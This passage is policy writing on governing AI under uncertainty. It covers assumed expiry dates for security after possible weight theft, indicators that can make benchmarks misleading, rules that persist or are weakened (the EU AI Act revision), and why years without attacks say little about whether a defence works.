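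Some expiry events go undetected. Suppose a developer thinks there was a 20% chance that somebody stole its weights last year, and that it would have noticed 30% of thefts. A year without an alarm should lower its estimate only to about 15%. Defenders therefore need an assumed expiry date as well as a trigger. At the hypothetical theft rate of 0.3 a year used earlier, the chance of theft passes 50% after about 2.3 years. By then, defenders should have protections that work even if the model has been stolen.

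Benchmarks can also be misleading because of better tools, memorised answers or a poor choice of what to measure. The AI Futures Project had relied on the length of coding tasks that models could complete, although nobody knew how long those tasks would have to be to show that AI could replace programmers. In August 2026, it added estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers' work, which is closer to the outcome it wants to predict. But these estimates rely partly on developers' own reports, which may be too optimistic. Planners are safer using several indicators with different weaknesses, such as test scores, incident reports and the time between a software repair and the first attack on the flaw.

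Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that rules tend to persist despite new evidence because they were hard to agree on. They want regulators to keep collecting evidence and adjusting a rule for as long as it is in force. Early rules may also address the wrong danger. When steam trains were new, authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the greater danger of exploding pressure vessels.

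Making rules easier to change also makes them easier to weaken. When the European Commission announced plans to revise its AI Act before the law was fully in force, campaigners saw the move as a concession to American pressure. Publishing the conditions for revising a rule in advance would make it easier to tell whether evidence or lobbying had caused a change. Legislators could also make detailed requirements expire unless renewed, but keep the underlying legal authority permanent so that a deadlocked parliament doesn't leave the regulator powerless.

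The opposite mistake is to drop a measure because nothing bad has happened. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and a measure halves it. The chance of three years without such an attack is 93% with the measure and 86% without it, so three years without one are almost no evidence of whether the measure works. Blocked attempts, near misses and drill results are much more informative. If a defence fails a drill, the office should repair or replace it, even if there has been no attack that year.
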